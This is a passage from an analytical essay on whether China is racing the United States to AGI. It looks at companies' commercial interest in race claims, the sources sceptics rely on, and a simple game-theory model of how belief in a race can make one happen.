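Companies have used the race with China to argue for many different things. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale AI won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned a Californian safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice to the Trump administration, including as a reason to relax copyright rules for training data. Shortly after publishing "Situational Awareness", Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion.

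AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the idea of an arms race "a critical asset for US AI firms". The examples support this, but they don't show that the companies are insincere or wrong. Someone who believed that AGI would decide the balance of power might well start a fund to invest in it. When people stand to gain from a claim they make, that is a reason to look for evidence from other sources, as with the Air Force's missile estimates.

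Commercial interests also seem to affect what companies want done about the race more than whether they talk about one. Anthropic argues that America must restrict chip exports to stay ahead. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls the restrictions misguided and says America "wins" by sharing its technology with the world. If commercial interest alone decided what companies said about China, Nvidia might deny that there was a race.

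Some of the sceptics' sources have interests too. Beijing would like access to American chips, so it benefits if Americans believe it isn't racing. Four of the sceptics' usual sources (the AI+ plan, the Five-Year Plan, People's Daily and official speeches) come from the Chinese state or party. Scholars at Tsinghua University, such as Xiao and colleagues, urge Washington to stop treating China only as a rival. They may be right, but they could not easily publish the opposite view. This is another reason to give more weight to actions that require Beijing to give something up, such as turning away H200 chips.

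### Which explanation fits

Shared evidence is enough to explain why so many people accept the weak claim. Chinese research, investment and models all supported it, and people could see this without consulting one another.

Evidence about China does less to explain the strong claim, that China is racing to AGI, because worry about such a race grew most after the release of ChatGPT, which was news about AI, not about China. A shared assumption could account for much of this growth. If officials already expected rivals to seize any decisive weapon, each of them could have independently concluded that China would race for AGI once they thought AGI might be near.

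Experts had many opportunities to double count evidence, because many claims go back to the 2017 plan and much of the talk of a race is unsourced. But they seldom said how confident they were, so we can't tell from the record whether anyone made this mistake. There is even less evidence about polarization. Qian's article would be surprising if the two camps were steadily pushing each other further apart, but one article is weak evidence about a whole field.

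Commercial interest is the easiest explanation to document, because advertisements, contracts and lobbying are on record. It probably does more to explain why Americans so often hear the claim that China is racing to AGI than why any particular expert believes it. The two are connected, though, because when companies pay to repeat a claim, a senator will hear it many times from people who have learned nothing new about China.

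### How a false claim could come true

If enough officials believe a race to AGI is under way, they may start one. Suppose America and China each choose whether to race or hold back, and China's preferences mirror America's. The table shows how good each outcome is for America.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **America holds back** | 3 | 0 |
| **America races** | 2 | 1 |

Both countries do best if neither races, because they then have more time to make AI safe. Each does worst if it holds back while the other races. With these numbers, America does better to race only if it thinks China is more than 50 per cent likely to. An official who hears one good report that China is racing, and correctly raises her estimate from 20 to 43 per cent, will recommend holding back. If she hears the same report from a second colleague and counts it as new evidence, she reaches 69 per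 cent and recommends racing. Once China sees America race, its best choice is to race as well, which makes her belief true and leaves both countries worse off.

Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which American technology controls and Chinese responses make each other more severe. The Five-Year Plan shows some signs of this. Triolo writes in the DigiChina forum that it focuses more on security than the previous plan, which China drafted before the American chip controls. But the previous plan also came before ChatGPT, so the change might have happened without the controls. Fu thinks that as competition with Washington intensifies, Xi may put rivalry ahead of caution and speed up.

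Talk of a race can also weaken advocates of restraint in each country. In summer 2025 the American researcher Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. One Chinese participant said the plan made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules.

The argument depends on what each side thinks it would gain by racing alone. If racing alone were worth 4 to America instead of 2, because the winner would dominate the world for good, America would do better to race whatever China did. The same would be true for China, so neither side's choice would depend on its beliefs about the other. People who are convinced that AGI brings lasting dominance therefore have little reason to fear a self-fulfilling prophecy. Those who do fear one are assuming that both governments would prefer to hold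 back if each could trust the other to do the same.

Warnings of a race can be self-fulfilling, which makes later evidence for them harder to interpret. A huge AGI project launched by Beijing in 2027 would not show that China had an AGI Manhattan Project when Altman reportedly said so in 2017. The new project might be a response to American policy that the warnings helped bring about. Many people would still say that those who warned of a race had been right all along.
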